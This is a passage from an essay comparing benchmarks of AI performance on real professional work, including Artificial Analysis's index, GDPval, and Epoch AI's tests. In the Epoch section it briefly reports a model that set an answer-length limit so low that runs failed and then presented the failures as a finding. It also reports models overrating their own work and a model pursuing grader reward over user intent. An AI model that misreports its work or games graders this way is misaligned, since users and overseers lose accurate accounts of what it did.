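| Science | CritPt | 10% | An official grading program |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy, and how rarely the model invents an answer |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | A model compares the answer with a key |

The main open-ended part is AA-Briefcase, which gives a model 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. Models from three companies judge the work on each task against a rubric and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of other models' work. In an early round, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria (The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*).

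AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, make up 20% of the index. One could also count part of FrontierCode, since its rubric covers more than whether the code runs. None of the nine tests involves writing a story, translating, editing a user's own text or giving advice about a personal decision. Writing and practical guidance made up about half of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, so the index is a poor match for how the public uses chatbots, though a better one for office and technical work. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply to every use, but calls it a more useful summary than any other existing metric.

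Open-ended quality has a fairly small effect on the total. Artificial Analysis converts each AA-Briefcase Elo rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to the score. At a weight of 15%, that adds 0.75 points on the 100-point index, the same amount a model would gain by solving another 5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

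The rubric judges also see only the finished work, not the files it cites. They are told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a citation because they can't open the source. An invented reference that is specific and well formed could therefore pass, unless another criterion caught it.

Readers can avoid some of these problems by looking at the category scores instead of the total. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Someone who only wants help with reports can ignore the science score.

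### GDPval and work that experts compare

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals both set the tasks and judge the results. Researchers at OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The occupations had to be mostly digital, which, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, meant that people could do at least 60% of the work on a computer. Experts with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, then built tasks from their own work. In one task, a police firearms instructor has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, an average of five per occupation.

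The graders are also experts. They compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, a figure that Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* repeats from critics of the test. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Expertise doesn't seem to have increased agreement much, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed about as often, though on different tasks and with different choices.

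The number of tasks also limits how small a difference between models GDPval can detect. If a model wins about half of 220 comparisons, chance can move its win rate by six or seven points in either direction. Adding graders for each task would reduce the noise from disagreement among graders, but not the noise that comes from which 220 tasks OpenAI published.

When the test came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals overall. Transformer reports that the model equalled or beat them on much of the work of software developers and editors. OpenAI's models had gone from winning about 10% of comparisons to 35% within a year. The result for editors is a good sign for information transformation, although a professional editor's brief usually gives more detail about what the client wants than a request to shorten a letter does.

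OpenAI has since written a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol improved by 5.3 points. Outsiders can't repeat an internal test, so these gains are mainly evidence of what OpenAI now tries to improve. But they count against the strongest form of premise 4, in which developers pursue only what a program can score.

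The choice of occupations is another value judgement. Selecting sectors by their contribution to the economy leaves out everything people do for themselves, including the letter to an old friend. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to this selection, but because they think many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of an expensive model. They want tests of leading models to concentrate on the fields where such a model makes the most difference, so their benchmark, GDPx, omits government and real estate and includes chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. Both selections are reasonable for their different purposes.

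Critics, including Transformer when the test appeared, also point out that GDPval's prompts supply all the information the model needs. Models did well when given a brief, the data and the formatting rules, but less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client really wants. Two other tests of professional work show much worse results. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture or video editing, and people judge whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent at the test's release had managed 2.5%.

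The second test, BankerToolBench, covers the work of junior investment bankers (The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*). Bankers rated none of the models' spreadsheets, slides and memos ready to send to a client, but 69% said they would use the AI's work as a starting point. A test that passes only finished work misses this value. Most people who ask a chatbot to draft a letter also expect to edit it before sending it.

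### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how well models would do its employees' jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI several tasks from his work. According to Epoch AI, he counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result, and the AI completed none of them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into a test with five categories of work that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The rubrics apply the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model, and anything lower means somebody would have to reject or revise the result. In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

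A model that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier criteria. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

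The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), came out on 17 November and tested six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so letting them grade themselves would have made Epoch's results less reliable.

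The 17-point gap is some of the most direct evidence that benchmark scores can miss differences that matter at work. Epoch has little reason to exaggerate the gap, since it publishes the index that didn't predict it. If the tasks and rubrics were comparable between the rounds, Anthropic's model gained 17 points over its predecessor and OpenAI's gained nothing. Yet Astra had improved by 6.2 points on OpenAI's GDPval v2.

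This result may not generalise. Epoch is one small employer whose staff mostly do research, and its rubrics reflect its own taste in charts and prose. If the average covers five equally weighted categories, as it did in October, a 17-point gap is 85 points in total, and a single category in which Astra did very badly could account for nearly all of them. A law firm or an advertising agency might have found a different gap, or one in the opposite direction.

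The finding that no model passed any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch keeps in the test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, which is arguably the clearest case of automation in the project. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing at the tasks that remain.

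Other people's experience gives Epoch's result some support. Most of the reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* were negative. Every, a company with a team of about 30, tried the model on its own coding, writing and design, and nobody who tried it switched to it. The team thought the model's writing had got worse. But Every's work, like Epoch's, involves a lot of writing and design, so the two may have noticed the same weakness. Several users with hard mathematical problems were delighted with the model, and one found that it wrote more clearly than Claude. Sam Altman said OpenAI still had work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

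Astra came first on two broad tests of professional tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, though Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. On GDPx, Astra's largest gain was in alignment, one of the eleven fields. It scored 37.6% there, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't reveal personal data. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers Astra "pretty misaligned", because it tends to pursue what an automatic grader would reward instead of what the user meant. He and the GDPx result can both be right, because a test can specify in advance that a model should ask permission and protect personal data, but understanding what a user wants is a much more open-ended part of alignment.

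### Cost, repeatability and gaming

Tests closer to real work generally cost more and are harder to repeat. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on how each test works.

| Form | Cost per model | Repeatability | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questions matched to queries (MixEval) | Very low | High | Moderate, because the questions change but come from public tests | Low, because only the subjects match |
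| Real requests with checklists (WildBench) | Low | High with the same judge | Low if developers train towards the judge | Fairly high for chat |
| Composite index (Artificial Analysis) | Moderate to high | High within one version | Mixed, because some tests are private | Depends on the tests and weights |
| Expert comparison (GDPval) | High | Moderate | Low for public tasks, higher for private ones | High for well-specified paid work |
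| An employer's own tasks (Epoch AI) | High | Low | Fairly high, because few developers would train for one employer | Very high for that employer |

Much of the work in a realistic test is done before any model takes it. The 172 bankers who designed BankerToolBench's 100 tasks spent more than 5,700 hours on them, or over 57 hours per task. Running a demanding test can also be expensive. On AA-Briefcase, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, so running all 91 tasks with Fable would have cost over $2,800. Human graders add to the expense each time a developer tests a new version.

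Replacing the graders with model judges makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat. Artificial Analysis does this with GDPval's 220 public tasks and reports the results separately from its main index. But a developer can then train a model to score well with those judges, which can make a rising score misleading.

Public tasks are also easier to train for, whoever grades them. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, wrote an extended set of GDPval tasks and kept it private. It then compared models' scores on the two sets:

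| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 came last of these five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder, which could explain why every score fell but is less likely to explain why Fable lost 13 points and Gemini lost 27. Training on the public tasks, or on close imitations of them, would produce this pattern, but so would private tasks that happened to suit Fable. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are unreliable.

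Keeping a benchmark's tasks private makes it harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or typical. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about APEX-Agents, a test built from the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers. Its makers used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work.

A person choosing a model for private use can easily apply Ho's standard by giving two models a few old letters to shorten and seeing which drafts are worth sending. That test would reflect the person's own needs better than any published ranking, but a developer could learn very little from it about what anyone else wants.
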